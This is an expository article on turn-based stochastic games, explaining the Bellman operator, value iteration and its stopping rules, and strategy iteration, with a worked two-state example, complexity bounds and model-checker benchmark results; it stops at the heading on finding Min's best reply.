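# Strategy iteration for turn-based stochastic games: how it works, how many iterations it needs, and how it compares with value iteration

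## Turn-based stochastic games and what it means to solve one

A turn-based stochastic game is a mathematical model of two opponents who make decisions one at a time in a partly random world. The game has finitely many states, each belonging to one of the players. When play reaches a state, the player it belongs to chooses an action, which determines a payment between the players and the probability of each possible next state. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss. Backgammon nearly fits this description, except that its only payment comes at the end. Software verification also uses the model, with the program as one player and a hostile environment as the other.

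Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced a game that moves between states depending on chance and the players' choices. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, count it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley's players act simultaneously in every state; turn-based games are the special case in which only one player has a choice in each state. If one player never has a choice, the game is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single decision maker facing chance.

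### The model

The two players are Max, who wants the total payment to be high, and Min, who makes the payments and wants the total to be low. The definition here follows *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games* (Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick, 2010), but uses payoffs that Max tries to maximise instead of costs that the first player tries to minimise. The game has n states, each belonging to Max or Min, and m actions, each belonging to a single state. Every state has at least one action, so play can always continue. Each action a has a payoff r(a), which Min pays to Max (if it is negative, Max pays Min), and a probability p(t|a) of moving to each state t. The game also has a discount factor γ, strictly between 0 and 1.

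Play goes on forever. If the players take the actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, Max's total is

r(a₀) + γ·r(a₁) + γ²·r(a₂) + …

and both players care about the expected value of this sum. With γ = 0.9, a payment ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value. Discounting also keeps the total finite: if no payoff is larger than M in size, the sum cannot exceed M/(1 − γ).

According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game*, Shapley assumed that the game has a nonzero chance of ending at every step, instead of using a discount factor. If that chance is always 1 − γ, the two models agree, because Max receives a payoff k steps ahead only if the game lasts k steps, which happens with probability γᵏ. For example, a discount factor of 0.9 is equivalent to a one in ten chance of stopping after each move.

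A two-state game with γ = 0.9 illustrates most of what follows. State 1 belongs to Max. Action a1 gives Max a reward of 1 and stays in state 1, while a2 gives a reward of 0 and moves to state 2. State 2 belongs to Min. Action b1 gives Max a reward of 3 and moves to state 1. Action b2 gives Max a reward of only 2.2, but it moves to state 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise stays in state 2, where Min must give Max another reward.

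### Strategies and what they are worth

A player's strategy can, in general, depend on the whole history of play and choose actions at random. Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, starts with this definition, then restricts it to strategies that depend only on the current state and the time, and then to those that depend only on the current state. Hansen and colleagues also rule out randomization. They define a strategy as a fixed choice of one action in each state the player controls, and nearly all work on strategy iteration uses the word this way.

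Once both players have fixed their strategies, there is nothing left to decide and only chance moves the game. Write v(s) for Max's expected total when play starts in state s. If a is the action that the strategies prescribe in s, then

v(s) = r(a) + γ · Σₜ p(t|a) v(t).

This gives n linear equations in n unknowns, and because γ is below 1 they always have exactly one solution. In the example, the pair (a2, b2) gives v(1) = 0.9·v(2) and v(2) = 2.2 + 0.45·v(1) + 0.45·v(2). Substituting the first equation into the second leaves 0.145·v(2) = 2.2, so v(2) = 15.17 and v(1) = 13.66. There are only four pairs, and the others work out the same way:

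| Strategy pair | Total from state 1 | Total from state 2 | Who gains by changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a1, b1) | 10 | 12 | Max |
| (a1, b2) | 10 | 12.18 | Max, and Min too |
| (a2, b1) | 14.21 | 15.79 | Min |
| (a2, b2) | 13.66 | 15.17 | nobody |

A best reply to an opponent's fixed strategy is a strategy that is optimal from every starting state. Min's best reply here depends on what Max does. Against a1 it is b1, the quickest way to state 1, which then costs Min only 1 per step. Against a2, which sends play straight back to state 2, it is b2. A best reply always exists because fixing the opponent's strategy turns the game into a Markov decision process, and every Markov decision process has a single strategy that is optimal from all states.

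The value of a state is the largest total that Max can guarantee from it, which is also the smallest total that Min can hold Max to. From state 1, Max can guarantee 10 with a1 and 13.66 with a2, whatever Min's strategy. Min can hold Max to 14.21 with b1 and to 13.66 with b2. The value of state 1 is therefore 13.66.

The table solves the example only if both players use fixed strategies, because it omits strategies that depend on the past or randomise. Listing every pair is also impractical for larger games, because a game with a hundred states and two actions in each has 2¹⁰⁰ pairs, about 10³⁰. Shapley's method deals with both problems by looking one step ahead.

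### The Bellman operator

Suppose somebody hands the players a list v with a guess at the value of each state. The player to move could then pick an action by adding its payoff to the discounted guess for the next state. The Bellman operator T, named after Richard Bellman, who developed the one-player theory in the 1950s, replaces each guess by the result of that choice:

(Tv)(s) = max over the actions a of s of [ r(a) + γ · Σₜ p(t|a) v(t) ], if s belongs to Max,

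and the same expression with min in place of max if s belongs to Min. The strategy that picks the best action in each state by this reckoning is the greedy strategy for v. In the example,

(Tv)(1) = max{ 1 + 0.9·v(1), 0.9·v(2) }

(Tv)(2) = min{ 3 + 0.9·v(1), 2.2 + 0.45·v(1) + 0.45·v(2) }.

The distance between two lists u and v, written ‖u − v‖, is the largest absolute difference between them in any one state. T satisfies ‖Tu − Tv‖ ≤ γ·‖u − v‖.

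To see this, take a state s of Max's and let a be the best action there under u. Under v, Max may have something better than a, so (Tv)(s) is at least r(a) + γ Σₜ p(t|a) v(t). Subtracting, the payoff r(a) cancels:

(Tu)(s) − (Tv)(s) ≤ γ · Σₜ p(t|a) · (u(t) − v(t)) ≤ γ · ‖u − v‖.

The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1 and an average of differences cannot exceed the largest of them. In a state that Min controls, the same two lines apply if a is the best action under v instead. Swapping u and v bounds the difference from the other side. The gap can shrink by exactly the factor γ. In the example, T turns (0, 0) into (1, 2.2) and (10, 10) into (10, 11.2), so a gap of 10 shrinks to 9.

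Because T shrinks all distances to at most γ < 1 times their size, it has exactly one fixed point, a list v* with Tv* = v*. If there were two, the distance between them would be at most γ times itself, and so zero. To see that one exists, apply T repeatedly, which is value iteration. Each step moves the list at most γ times as far as the step before, so the lists converge to a limit that T leaves unchanged.

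The pair (a2, b2) passes this test. With v(1) = 13.66 and v(2) = 15.17, a1 in state 1 gives 1 + 0.9·13.66 = 13.29 and a2 gives 13.66, so Max takes a2. In state 2, b1 gives 3 + 0.9·13.66 = 15.29 and b2 gives 15.17, so Min takes b2. The maximum in state 1 and the minimum in state 2 therefore equal v(1) and v(2). The pair (a2, b1) fails because, at its totals of 14.21 and 15.79, b2 gives 15.70 in state 2, slightly less than the 15.79 from b1.

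### Why the fixed point is the value

Let Max play the greedy strategy for v*, and let Min do anything at all, with memory and dice included. In a state of Max's, v*(s) equals the payoff plus the discounted v* of what comes next, because Max plays the maximising action. In a state of Min's, v*(s) is at most that, since v*(s) is the smallest figure any of Min's actions can produce. Chaining the inequality over t steps gives

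v*(s) ≤ (expected discounted payoffs of the first t steps) + γᵗ · (expected v* of the state reached).

As t grows, the last term goes to zero, and the right-hand side becomes Max's expected total. So Max gets at least v*(s) from every state s. The symmetric argument, with Min greedy and Max unrestricted, shows that Max gets at most v*(s). Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, follows Shapley's own proof, which has the same core. That proof ends the game after t steps with v* as the final payment, then lets t go to infinity.

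A greedy player in this argument doesn't need to randomise or remember past play. Randomising doesn't help because a random mixture of actions is worth the weighted average of their values, which is never above the value of the best one. Memory doesn't help because the future from state s is the same however play got there, which depends on the game having no last round. Farina notes that in games of fixed length the best action usually depends on the time left. In the example, with one step to go in state 1, Max should take a1 and collect 1, though a2 is the right choice in the endless game.

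A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if each is a best reply to the other, here from every starting state. If σ is optimal for Max and τ for Min, then σ secures at least v* and τ allows at most v*, so together they produce exactly v* and neither player can gain by deviating. Conversely, suppose σ and τ are best replies to each other and produce the totals w. Max could get at least v* against τ by switching to the greedy strategy, so w is at least v*. Min could likewise hold σ to at most v*, so w = v*. Since τ is a best reply to σ, no other strategy of Min gives Max less, so σ guarantees v*. By the same argument, τ allows at most v*. Hansen and colleagues credit Shapley with this equivalence and define an optimal pair as a Nash equilibrium. The equivalence implies that all equilibria of such a game have the same totals, which need not hold in games where the players' interests only partly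 conflict.

### When the players move at the same time

In Shapley's original game, each state has a table of payoffs. Max picks a row and Min picks a column, neither seeing the other's choice, and the chosen entry determines both the payment and the probabilities for the next state. There is still an operator that shrinks distances by the same factor. It adds the discounted expected guess for the next state to each entry, then replaces the current state's guess with the value of the resulting matrix game. However, the players may need to randomize to play optimally.

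Raghavan's *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games* gives a small example with discount factor γ = 0.5. Max receives 3 if the players choose row 1 and column 1, and 1 if they choose row 2 and column 2. In both cases the game stays in the same state. Any other combination pays 0 and moves the game to a state that pays 0 forever. If Max always chose row 1, Min would always choose column 2, so Max has to randomize, choosing row 1 about 30% of the time. The value v satisfies v = (3 + v/2)(1 + v/2)/(4 + v), so v = (2√13 − 4)/3, or about 1.07.

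That number is irrational, although the data consist of whole numbers and the fraction 1/2. An algorithm limited to adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing can therefore only approximate it. Turn-based games don't have this problem, because some pair of fixed strategies is optimal and its totals solve linear equations, whose solution is a fraction whenever the data are fractions. In the two-state example the values are exactly 396/29 and 440/29.

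### Planning and running time

*On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games* (Gurvich and Miltersen, 2008) defines solving a game as computing a pair of optimal non-random fixed strategies from a full description of the game. Computing the values instead makes little difference, since we can get optimal strategies from the values in one greedy step and get the values from the strategies by solving a system of linear equations. This is a planning problem because the algorithm is given every payoff and probability, so the only difficulty is computation. In reinforcement learning, the learner has to estimate the rules by playing.

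An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some polynomial in the length of the input. For a game, the input consists of n, m and the L bits needed to write the payoffs, the probabilities and γ as fractions. An algorithm is strongly polynomial if its number of arithmetic operations is at most a polynomial in n and m alone, however long the numbers are. For example, Gaussian elimination solves n linear equations in roughly n³ operations, regardless of how many digits the coefficients have.

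Whether a strongly polynomial algorithm exists was a famous problem in linear programming, the task of maximising a linear function under linear constraints. The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the ellipsoid method, the first polynomial algorithm for linear programming, needs more operations when the numbers get longer, and each operation also takes longer. OpenAI settled the question in November 2026 with a strongly polynomial method. One can write a Markov decision process as a linear program with one variable per state and one constraint per action, so the result covers one-player games at every discount factor. It does not carry over directly to two-player games, for which Hansen and colleagues knew of no comparably small linear program.

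If the discount factor γ is a constant such as 0.9, a factor of 1/(1 − γ) in a bound on the number of operations is also a constant, in this case 10. If γ is part of the input, the same factor can make the bound exponential in the input size, because γ = 1 − 2⁻ᵏ takes about k bits to write and makes the factor 2ᵏ. "Strongly polynomial" in the title of Hansen and colleagues' paper refers to a constant γ.

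### Simple stochastic games

The hardest discount factors are those close to 1, and researchers often study them through a game with no discounting. In Anne Condon's simple stochastic game, as Gurvich and Miltersen describe it, a pebble moves along the arrows of a directed graph. Max and Min each choose the next arrow at the vertices they own, and at the remaining vertices a fair coin flip determines which of two arrows the pebble follows. Max tries to maximise the probability that the pebble reaches a target vertex, and Min tries to minimise it. Optimal fixed strategies without randomness exist here too, and a pair of them is an exact Nash equilibrium. The proof is harder because without discounting T no longer shrinks distances and can have many fixed points. For example, if two vertices have arrows only to each other, assigning the same number to both satisfies their equations, whatever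 the number is.

Every discounted game translates into a simple stochastic game. The translation rescales the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and makes each action end normal play with probability 1 − γ. The pebble then moves to the target with probability equal to the rescaled payoff, and otherwise to a trap it cannot leave. The probability of reaching the target is 1 − γ times the rescaled discounted total. In the running example, dividing the payoffs by 3 makes b2 lead to each of the two states with probability 0.45, to the target with probability 0.073 and to the trap with probability 0.027. Under optimal play, the pebble reaches the target with probability 0.455 from state 1 and 0.506 from state 2. Gadgets made of fair coin flips can simulate these uneven probabilities.

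Gurvich and Miltersen also prove the converse, that a discounted game with γ close enough to 1 has the same optimal strategies as the game without discounting. For ten states and fractions made of integers no larger than 2, the value of γ they prove sufficient lies within 10⁻⁸⁰ of 1. It can still be written in fewer than 300 binary digits. Because the translation keeps the input short, a polynomial-time algorithm for discounted games with γ in the input would also solve simple stochastic games in polynomial time. Whether any such algorithm exists was still open when Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, showed how to solve simple stochastic games in quasipolynomial time, which is slightly slower than polynomial.

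## Value iteration: how it works and how many iterations it needs

Value iteration starts from any list of values v₀, usually all zeros, and repeatedly applies the Bellman operator, computing v₁ = Tv₀, v₂ = Tv₁ and so on. When it stops, each player adopts the greedy strategy for the last list. Each round evaluates every action once, averaging over at most n next states, so it takes about n·m arithmetic operations. A round of strategy iteration takes more because it has to find an exact best reply.

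If v₀ is zero, v_k(s) is the value of the game that starts in s and ends after k moves. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (2013), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, first published in 1995, similarly describe Bellman's one-player method as solving a one-stage problem, then a two-stage problem, and so on. The error in v_k comes from leaving out the payoffs after move k, whose total value is discounted by a factor of γᵏ.

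### The bound on the number of rounds

Since Tv* = v*, and T shrinks every distance to at most γ times its size,

‖v_k − v*‖ = ‖Tv_{k−1} − Tv*‖ ≤ γ·‖v_{k−1} − v*‖ ≤ … ≤ γᵏ·‖v₀ − v*‖.

Write E for the starting error ‖v₀ − v*‖. Because γᵏ is at most e^(−k(1−γ)), the error is at most ε as soon as

k ≥ (1/(1 − γ)) · ln(E/ε).

Each extra decimal digit of accuracy therefore takes about 2.3/(1 − γ) rounds, which is 23 for γ = 0.9 and 230 for γ = 0.99. The numbers of states and actions affect the work per round but don't appear in this count. If the iteration starts from zero, E is at most M/(1 − γ), where M is the largest absolute value of any payoff. The bound can be improved little in general, because in a game with one state and one action, with payoff 1, the value is 1/(1 − γ) and the error after k rounds from zero is exactly γᵏ/(1 − γ).

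The two-state example, with γ = 0.9 and values 13.66 and 15.17, runs like this:

| Round | State 1 | State 2 | Largest error | Greedy pair for this list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 15.17 | (a1, b2) |
| 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 12.97 | (a2, b2) |
| 2 | 1.98 | 3.64 | 11.68 | (a2, b2) |
| 3 | 3.28 | 4.73 | 10.44 | (a2, b2) |
| 4 | 4.26 | 5.80 | 9.40 | (a2, b2) |
| 5 | 5.22 | 6.73 | 8.45 | (a2, b2) |

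The greedy pair is optimal after one round, when the values are still off by almost 13, and it stays optimal. The players' choices depend only on the difference v(2) − v(1). Max prefers a2 whenever it is above 1.11, and Min prefers b2 whenever it is below 1.78. The difference is 1.2 after the first round, then 1.66, 1.45, 1.55 and 1.50, and it settles at 1.52, so it is between the two thresholds from the first round on. The values themselves take much longer to converge, because each round closes only a tenth of the remaining gap. They come within 0.01 of their true values in round 69. The bound γᵏ·E gives 70 rounds, and the formula with the logarithm gives 74.

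### What a greedy strategy can lose

Good strategies don't always arrive this early, so we need a guarantee that connects the accuracy of the values to the quality of the strategies. Suppose a list v is off by at most δ, and Max plays a strategy σ that is greedy for v. Let w be the list of totals that σ guarantees against any opponent, and let T_σ be the Bellman operator with Max restricted to σ. Then T_σ w = w, and T_σ v = Tv because σ is greedy for v. Both operators shrink distances by γ, so

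‖v* − w‖ ≤ ‖Tv* − Tv‖ + ‖T_σ v − T_σ w‖ ≤ γδ + γ·‖v − w‖ ≤ 2γδ + γ·‖v* − w‖,

which rearranges to

‖v* − w‖ ≤ 2γδ/(1 − γ).

The same holds for Min. If both players use greedy strategies for v, neither can gain more than twice this amount by deviating, so the pair is an ε-equilibrium with ε = 4γδ/(1 − γ).

For γ = 0.9, a greedy strategy can lose up to 18 times the error in the estimated values, and a small game reaches this limit. In the first state, Max either stays and pays Min 1.8, or pays nothing and moves to a second state where there are no more payments. Both states have value 0. Suppose the estimates are 1 for the first state and −1 for the second, so that δ = 1. Staying then appears to be worth −1.8 + 0.9 = −0.9, the same as leaving, so a greedy Max may stay forever and end up with −18. A small error can cause a large loss because the player repeats the wrong decision every time the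 state comes up.

In the running example, the guarantee after round 1 is only that the loss is at most 233, while the actual loss is zero.

### Stopping early when there is a discount

A better test uses the change from one round to the next. Suppose that a round raises every value by at least a and at most b. Adding a constant c to all the guesses adds γc to every entry of Tv, and raising guesses never lowers any entry. So the next round raises every value by at least γa and at most γb, the one after by at least γ²a and at most γ²b, and so on. Adding up all the future rounds gives

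v_k(s) + γa/(1 − γ) ≤ v*(s) ≤ v_k(s) + γb/(1 − γ).

The argument still works when one player is restricted to the greedy strategy for v_{k−1}. Max's greedy strategy guarantees at least the lower bound, and Min's holds Max to at most the upper bound, so each is at most γ(b − a)/(1 − γ) worse than optimal.

*Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies* (Feinberg and He, 2020) uses this as the stopping rule for one player. Iteration stops when b − a is at most (1 − γ)ε/γ, and the greedy strategy is then within ε of optimal. In the running example, round 5 raises the two values by 0.966 and 0.924, which places the value of state 1 between 13.54 and 13.92, although the list has only 5.22 there. By round 9 the interval is less than 0.02 wide, so its midpoint is within 0.01 of the true value. The list takes another 60 rounds to get that close.

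The gain depends on the game. Here, the random move in b2 mixes the two states, which quickly evens out the differences between them. Feinberg and He give a three-state problem with no randomness in which b − a shrinks by exactly a factor of γ in each round, so the rule stops no earlier than their worst-case bound.

### Recovering the exact answer

Values that are close enough to v* determine an optimal pair exactly, because the numbers involved are fractions with bounded denominators. Let d be a whole number such that every payoff and every product γ·p(t|a) is a multiple of 1/d. In the running example, d = 20. The values solve n linear equations, and multiplying them by d makes every coefficient a whole number. By Cramer's rule, each value is then a whole number divided by the determinant of the system, which is at most (2d)ⁿ.

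Now compare an action's worth under v*, meaning its payoff plus the discounted value of the next state, with the value of the state itself. The difference is a multiple of one over d times the determinant. An action that isn't optimal therefore falls short by at least

g = 1/(d·(2d)ⁿ).

If the list v is off by δ, the worth of each action is off by at most γδ. Once 2γδ is below g, no inferior action can overtake an optimal one, and the greedy pair must be optimal. Solving its linear equations then gives the exact values. The number of rounds that guarantees this is about

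(1/(1 − γ)) · [(n + 1)·ln(2d) + ln(2E)].

The term ln(2d) grows with the number of digits in the input. In the running example, g = 1/32,000 and the starting error is at most 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, so the guarantee holds after 137 rounds.

According to Feinberg and Huang's *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming* (2013), the best bound of this kind for one player is due to Paul Tseng, who proved in 1990 that the number of rounds is at most a polynomial in n, m, the number of input bits and 1/(1 − γ). So for a constant γ, value iteration finds an exact solution in polynomial time.

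One can also finish sooner by solving the linear equations of the greedy pair after any round and testing whether T leaves the solution unchanged. In the running example, this test succeeds after round 1. But it can succeed only when the greedy pair is optimal, and that can take arbitrarily many rounds if the input numbers have enough digits.

### Why value iteration is not strongly polynomial

Feinberg and Huang prove this with one player and three states. In state 1 the player chooses between a stream of payments and a single payment. The stream pays 0 in the first step and 1 in every later step, for a discounted total of γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 when γ = 0.9. The single payment is slightly less than 9, so the stream is the only optimal choice.

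After j rounds starting from zero, value iteration has counted only j of the stream's payments, so it estimates the stream's value as 9·(1 − 0.9ʲ). This estimate first exceeds a single payment of 8.991 after 66 rounds, and a single payment of 8.999991 after 132 rounds. Each additional digit 9 delays the right choice by about 22 rounds, although the game still has three states and the same number of actions.

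In the paper, the player has several single payments to choose from, and the best one falls short of the stream's value by a fraction e^(−M), where M can be any size. The greedy strategy is wrong until round M/ln(1/γ). Setting M = eᵐ makes the number of rounds exponential in the number of actions, and a faster-growing M makes the number of rounds grow faster still. So no bound in n and m alone can hold, even for a constant γ. Tseng's bound still holds, because writing down a payment so close to the stream's value takes a number of digits proportional to M.

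The player loses little from this failure, only nine millionths for taking 8.999991 instead of 9. Feinberg and He's bound on the rounds needed to find a nearly optimal strategy accordingly depends on ε, γ and the spread of the payoffs, but not on how many digits they have. In this example, starting from zero, the rule finds a strategy within 0.001 of optimal after at most 109 rounds, however many nines the single payment has. The hard part for value iteration is deciding between two almost equally good choices, and strategy iteration avoids this difficulty by computing exact totals.

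### Without discounting

All of these bounds contain 1/(1 − γ), so they don't apply to simple stochastic games, which have no discount. Value iteration still works on these games, starting with 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere. After k rounds, each entry is the probability that the pebble reaches the target within k steps under optimal play. The entries rise towards the true values, sometimes extremely slowly.

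*Solving simple stochastic games with few coin toss positions* (Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen, 2011) studies a game close to one that Condon used to show this. It has r coin-flip vertices, numbered 1 to r. Heads moves the pebble from vertex i to vertex i − 1, or from vertex 1 to the target. Tails sends it back to vertex r. The pebble reaches the target eventually with probability 1, so every vertex has value 1. Reaching the target from vertex r takes r heads in a row, which needs 2^(r+1) − 2 flips on average. For r = 20 that is about two million flips, and after a million rounds of value iteration the estimate for vertex 20 is still below 0.4.

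No game with r coin-flip vertices is slower than this one, at least for the version of value iteration that Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen analyse, where each round settles all the players' moves between two coin flips. Their simpler upper bound shows where the exponential comes from. If Max plays optimally, every vertex with a positive value has a route to the target that visits no vertex twice. This route passes at most r coin-flip vertices, so the pebble follows it with probability at least 2⁻ʳ. After i·r flips, the error is therefore at most (1 − 2⁻ʳ)ⁱ.

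Their sharper analysis reduces the number of rounds to the order of r·2ʳ for an error of 2⁻⁵ʳ. That error is small enough to recover the exact values by rounding, because the values are fractions with denominators of at most 4ʳ, and two different fractions of this kind differ by more than 2⁻⁴ʳ. The method is practical for games with many vertices and few coin flips.

When the probabilities are uneven, the corresponding bound depends on the smallest one. For games that are certain to end, Chatterjee, Luo and colleagues state in *Algorithms for Linear Equations with Min and Max Operators* that every n rounds multiply the error by at most 1 − p^(n−1)·q, where p is the smallest positive probability of any move and q is the smallest positive chance that the game ends at a step where it can end.

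### Why a small change is no reason to stop

Value iteration software has often stopped when no entry changes by more than some tolerance, such as 10⁻⁶, in one round. With a discount factor γ, later rounds can change an entry by at most γ/(1 − γ) times the largest change in the last round, so this rule is safe if the tolerance allows for that factor. Without a discount there is no such limit, so the rule is not safe.

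The coin game with r = 20 shows how badly the rule can fail. In round k, only vertex k changes, from 0 to 2⁻ᵏ. The change in round 20 is 2⁻²⁰, which is less than 10⁻⁶, so the rule stops the computation. It returns about one in a million for vertex 20, whose true value is 1.

The same thing happens in PRISM and Storm, model checkers that engineers use to compute the probability that a system reaches some good or bad state. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) gave both tools a small one-player problem whose answer is 0.75. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, both returned 0.7248. Tightening the tolerance to 10⁻⁸ gave 0.7497, but a user who didn't know the answer couldn't tell how close that was.

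One safe alternative is to run the number of rounds that the worst-case bound prescribes, but that number is exponential and most problems need far fewer. *Interval iteration* avoids these extra rounds by computing a second list that starts at 1 everywhere except at vertices that cannot reach the target. The first list approaches the true values from below and the second from above, so the distance between them bounds the error. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), popular model checkers had no sound stopping rule until about a decade earlier. On Quatmann and Katoen's problem, interval iteration gives an answer correct to within 10⁻⁶ but takes about 300,000 rounds.

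The upper list can also get stuck. Suppose Max can either keep the pebble where it is or send it to a fair coin flip between the target and a trap. The value is 1/2, but the upper list starts at 1 and stays there forever, because staying put appears to be worth 1. With one player, this can be fixed by merging every set of vertices in which the pebble can circulate forever into a single vertex and deleting the loops. In a two-player game this fails because the vertices of such a set can have different values. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Azeem, Křetínský and Weininger, 2024) describes the usual substitute, called deflating, which repeatedly looks for groups of vertices that may share one value and lowers their upper estimates to what Max can get by taking the best exit. In the example, this lowers the estimate to 1/2 at once.

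The proof that the two lists meet assumes exact arithmetic. With floating-point numbers, rounding errors may keep the lists from converging to a single point, according to *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025).

In a stochastic parity game, each state carries a number, and one player wins if the smallest number that appears infinitely often is even. The winning probabilities are in general neither the smallest nor the largest fixed point of the Bellman operator, so neither list is guaranteed to converge to them. *Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games* (Phalakarn and Hasuo, 2026) gave the first value iteration with two-sided bounds for these games. In each round, the method also computes the regions where one player wins with certainty and uses them to adjust the bounds.

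### Sound value iteration

Quatmann and Katoen's own method, sound value iteration, gets its bounds from a geometric series. For each undecided vertex s it tracks two probabilities: reach(s), that the pebble arrives at the target within k steps, and stay(s), that after k steps it is still undecided. Suppose first that nobody has a choice, and let h be the undecided vertex with the highest value. A pebble starting at h either arrives within k steps or is then at some undecided vertex, whose value is at most that of h. So

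value(h) ≤ reach(h) + stay(h)·value(h), and hence value(h) ≤ reach(h)/(1 − stay(h)).

The largest ratio reach(s)/(1 − stay(s)) is thus an upper bound u on the value of every undecided vertex, and by the same reasoning the smallest is a lower bound l. The value of s lies between reach(s) + stay(s)·l and reach(s) + stay(s)·u.

Azeem and colleagues illustrate the effect with a vertex where the pebble stays with probability 0.98, reaches the target with probability 0.01 and otherwise falls into a trap. Interval iteration needs 682 rounds for an accuracy of 10⁻⁶. Sound value iteration needs one, because the ratio 0.01/(1 − 0.98) = 1/2 is already the exact value. In the coin game with r = 20, all the ratios equal 1 after 20 rounds, so sound value iteration finishes in the round where the naive rule stopped with an answer of one in a million.

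When a player has choices, the ratios are valid only for the strategies that produced them. In one of Quatmann and Katoen's examples, the true probability is 0.5, but the largest ratio after two rounds is 0.29, so it would be a false upper bound. The algorithm therefore never moves the bound past the point where a different action would become the better choice, which keeps the bound at 0.75 in that example. On 130 benchmark problems with at most one player, their implementation was about 20% faster than interval iteration on average.

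Azeem and colleagues extended sound value iteration to two players and to games in which the pebble can circulate forever. Deflating doesn't carry over directly, because the method keeps no separate upper estimate for each vertex to lower. Their version breaks the sets where the pebble can circulate into smaller pieces, finds the best exits from each, and postpones a vertex's update for a round when it would worsen the vertex's upper bound.

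In a test on 40 instances of two-player games, at an accuracy of 10⁻⁶, sound value iteration needed fewer rounds than interval iteration with deflating on 10 instances, more on 10, and the same number on 20. It did better on games where the pebble repeatedly returns to earlier vertices by chance. On one family of such games, the difference in rounds doubled with each step up in size, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. On a family where interval iteration did better, the difference stayed the same as the games grew.

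On one-player benchmarks the new method won most of the contests that simple graph search didn't already settle. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | States | Rounds, interval iteration | Rounds, sound value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| zeroconf_correct_min | 670 | 215 | 22 |
| zeroconf_correct_max | 670 | 136 | 37 |
| consensus_disagree | 1,040 | 10,910 | 8,746 |
| csma_all_before_max | 1,038 | 16 | 16 |
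| wlan_dl | 542,503 | 333 | 348 |

On wlan_dl, the safeguard against false bounds froze the lower bound at 0 in round 79, though the true probability is 0.9998. Azeem and colleagues report rounds but not running times, because their program is a prototype. Each round of sound value iteration also does extra work to maintain its bounds, so methods that need the same number of rounds may take different amounts of time.

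## Strategy iteration step by step

Value iteration can take many rounds to pin down the values even when the greedy strategies are already optimal after one. Strategy iteration works on the strategies directly. It keeps one strategy for Max, calculates exactly what that strategy guarantees, and changes it wherever another action would do better:

```
choose any strategy σ for Max
repeat
    τ ← a best reply of Min to σ
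    v ← the totals that the pair (σ, τ) produces
    for each state s of Max:
        if some action a of s has r(a) + γ·Σ p(t|a)·v(t) > v(s):
            σ(s) ← the action for which this sum is largest
until no state changed
return σ, τ, v
```

Because τ is a best reply to σ, v(s) is exactly what σ guarantees from s, so Max has a strategy with a known guarantee after every iteration. The algorithm works equally well with the roles reversed, improving Min's strategy against Max's best replies, and the totals then decrease to the game's values.

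### A run on the two-state example

Suppose Max starts with a1 in the example with γ = 0.9. Min's best reply is b1, and the totals are 10 and 12. At these totals, a2 is worth 0.9·12 = 10.8, which is more than the 10 from a1, so Max switches to a2.

Against a2, Min's best reply is b2 instead of b1, and the totals become 13.66 and 15.17. These are the values of the game, so Max has no better action and the algorithm stops with the optimal pair (a2, b2).

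If Min had kept b1 instead of switching to the new reply, the totals would have been 14.21 and 15.79. Max would have found nothing to improve in that case either, because a1 is worth only 13.79, so the algorithm would have stopped with a total that Max cannot guarantee.

### Why it ends with an equilibrium

The proof uses one quantity, the gain of an action at the current totals. For an action a of state s,

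g(a) = r(a) + γ · Σₜ p(t|a) v(t) − v(s).

The actions that σ and τ prescribe have gain 0, since v solves their linear equations. Now let the players use any other pair of strategies. If play starts in s and the players take the actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, then

new total from s = v(s) + expected value of [ g(a₀) + γ·g(a₁) + γ²·g(a₂) + … ].

We can check this by writing out the gains. Each gain is the payoff plus the discounted v of the next state minus the v of the current state. The v added at one step cancels the v subtracted at the next, so only the payoffs and −v(s) are left.

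No action of Min's can have a negative gain, because otherwise Min could lower the total by switching to it in that state, and τ would not be a best reply. After Max switches, every action in the new strategy has a gain of at least 0, and the new ones have a gain above 0. So whatever Min replies, play never includes an action with a negative gain. The new strategy therefore guarantees at least v(s) from every state s, and at least v(s) plus the gain of the new action from a state where Max switched.

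In the example, a2 has gain 0.8 and b2 has gain 0.1 at the totals 10 and 12. The discounted gains along the play of (a2, b2) add up to 3.66 from state 1 and 3.17 from state 2, which is how much the totals rose.

When the algorithm stops, none of Max's actions has a positive gain and none of Min's has a negative one. By the same formula, Max cannot raise the total from any state by changing strategy, and Min cannot lower it. The two strategies are best replies to each other, so they form a Nash equilibrium and v is the list of values.

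Each new strategy guarantees more than the last, so no strategy repeats and the algorithm must stop. The number of iterations is therefore at most the number of Max's strategies, which is the product of the numbers of actions in Max's states. With two actions in each of 30 states, this bound is about a billion, but the algorithm usually takes far fewer iterations. For a constant γ the number of iterations is polynomial in n and m, although it can be exponential when γ is allowed to approach 1.

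Even the crude bound doesn't depend on how many digits the payoffs have. Value iteration took 132 rounds to rank a stream of payments worth 9 above a single payment of 8.999991. Strategy iteration starting from the single payment finds the gain of 0.000009 in its first iteration, switches to the stream, and stops.

Hansen and colleagues describe a version that picks the greedy action in every state and stops when the strategy does not change. This version must keep the current action whenever it is among the best, because otherwise it could alternate forever between equally good actions. The pseudocode above avoids this problem by switching only for a strict improvement.

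### Finding Min's best reply

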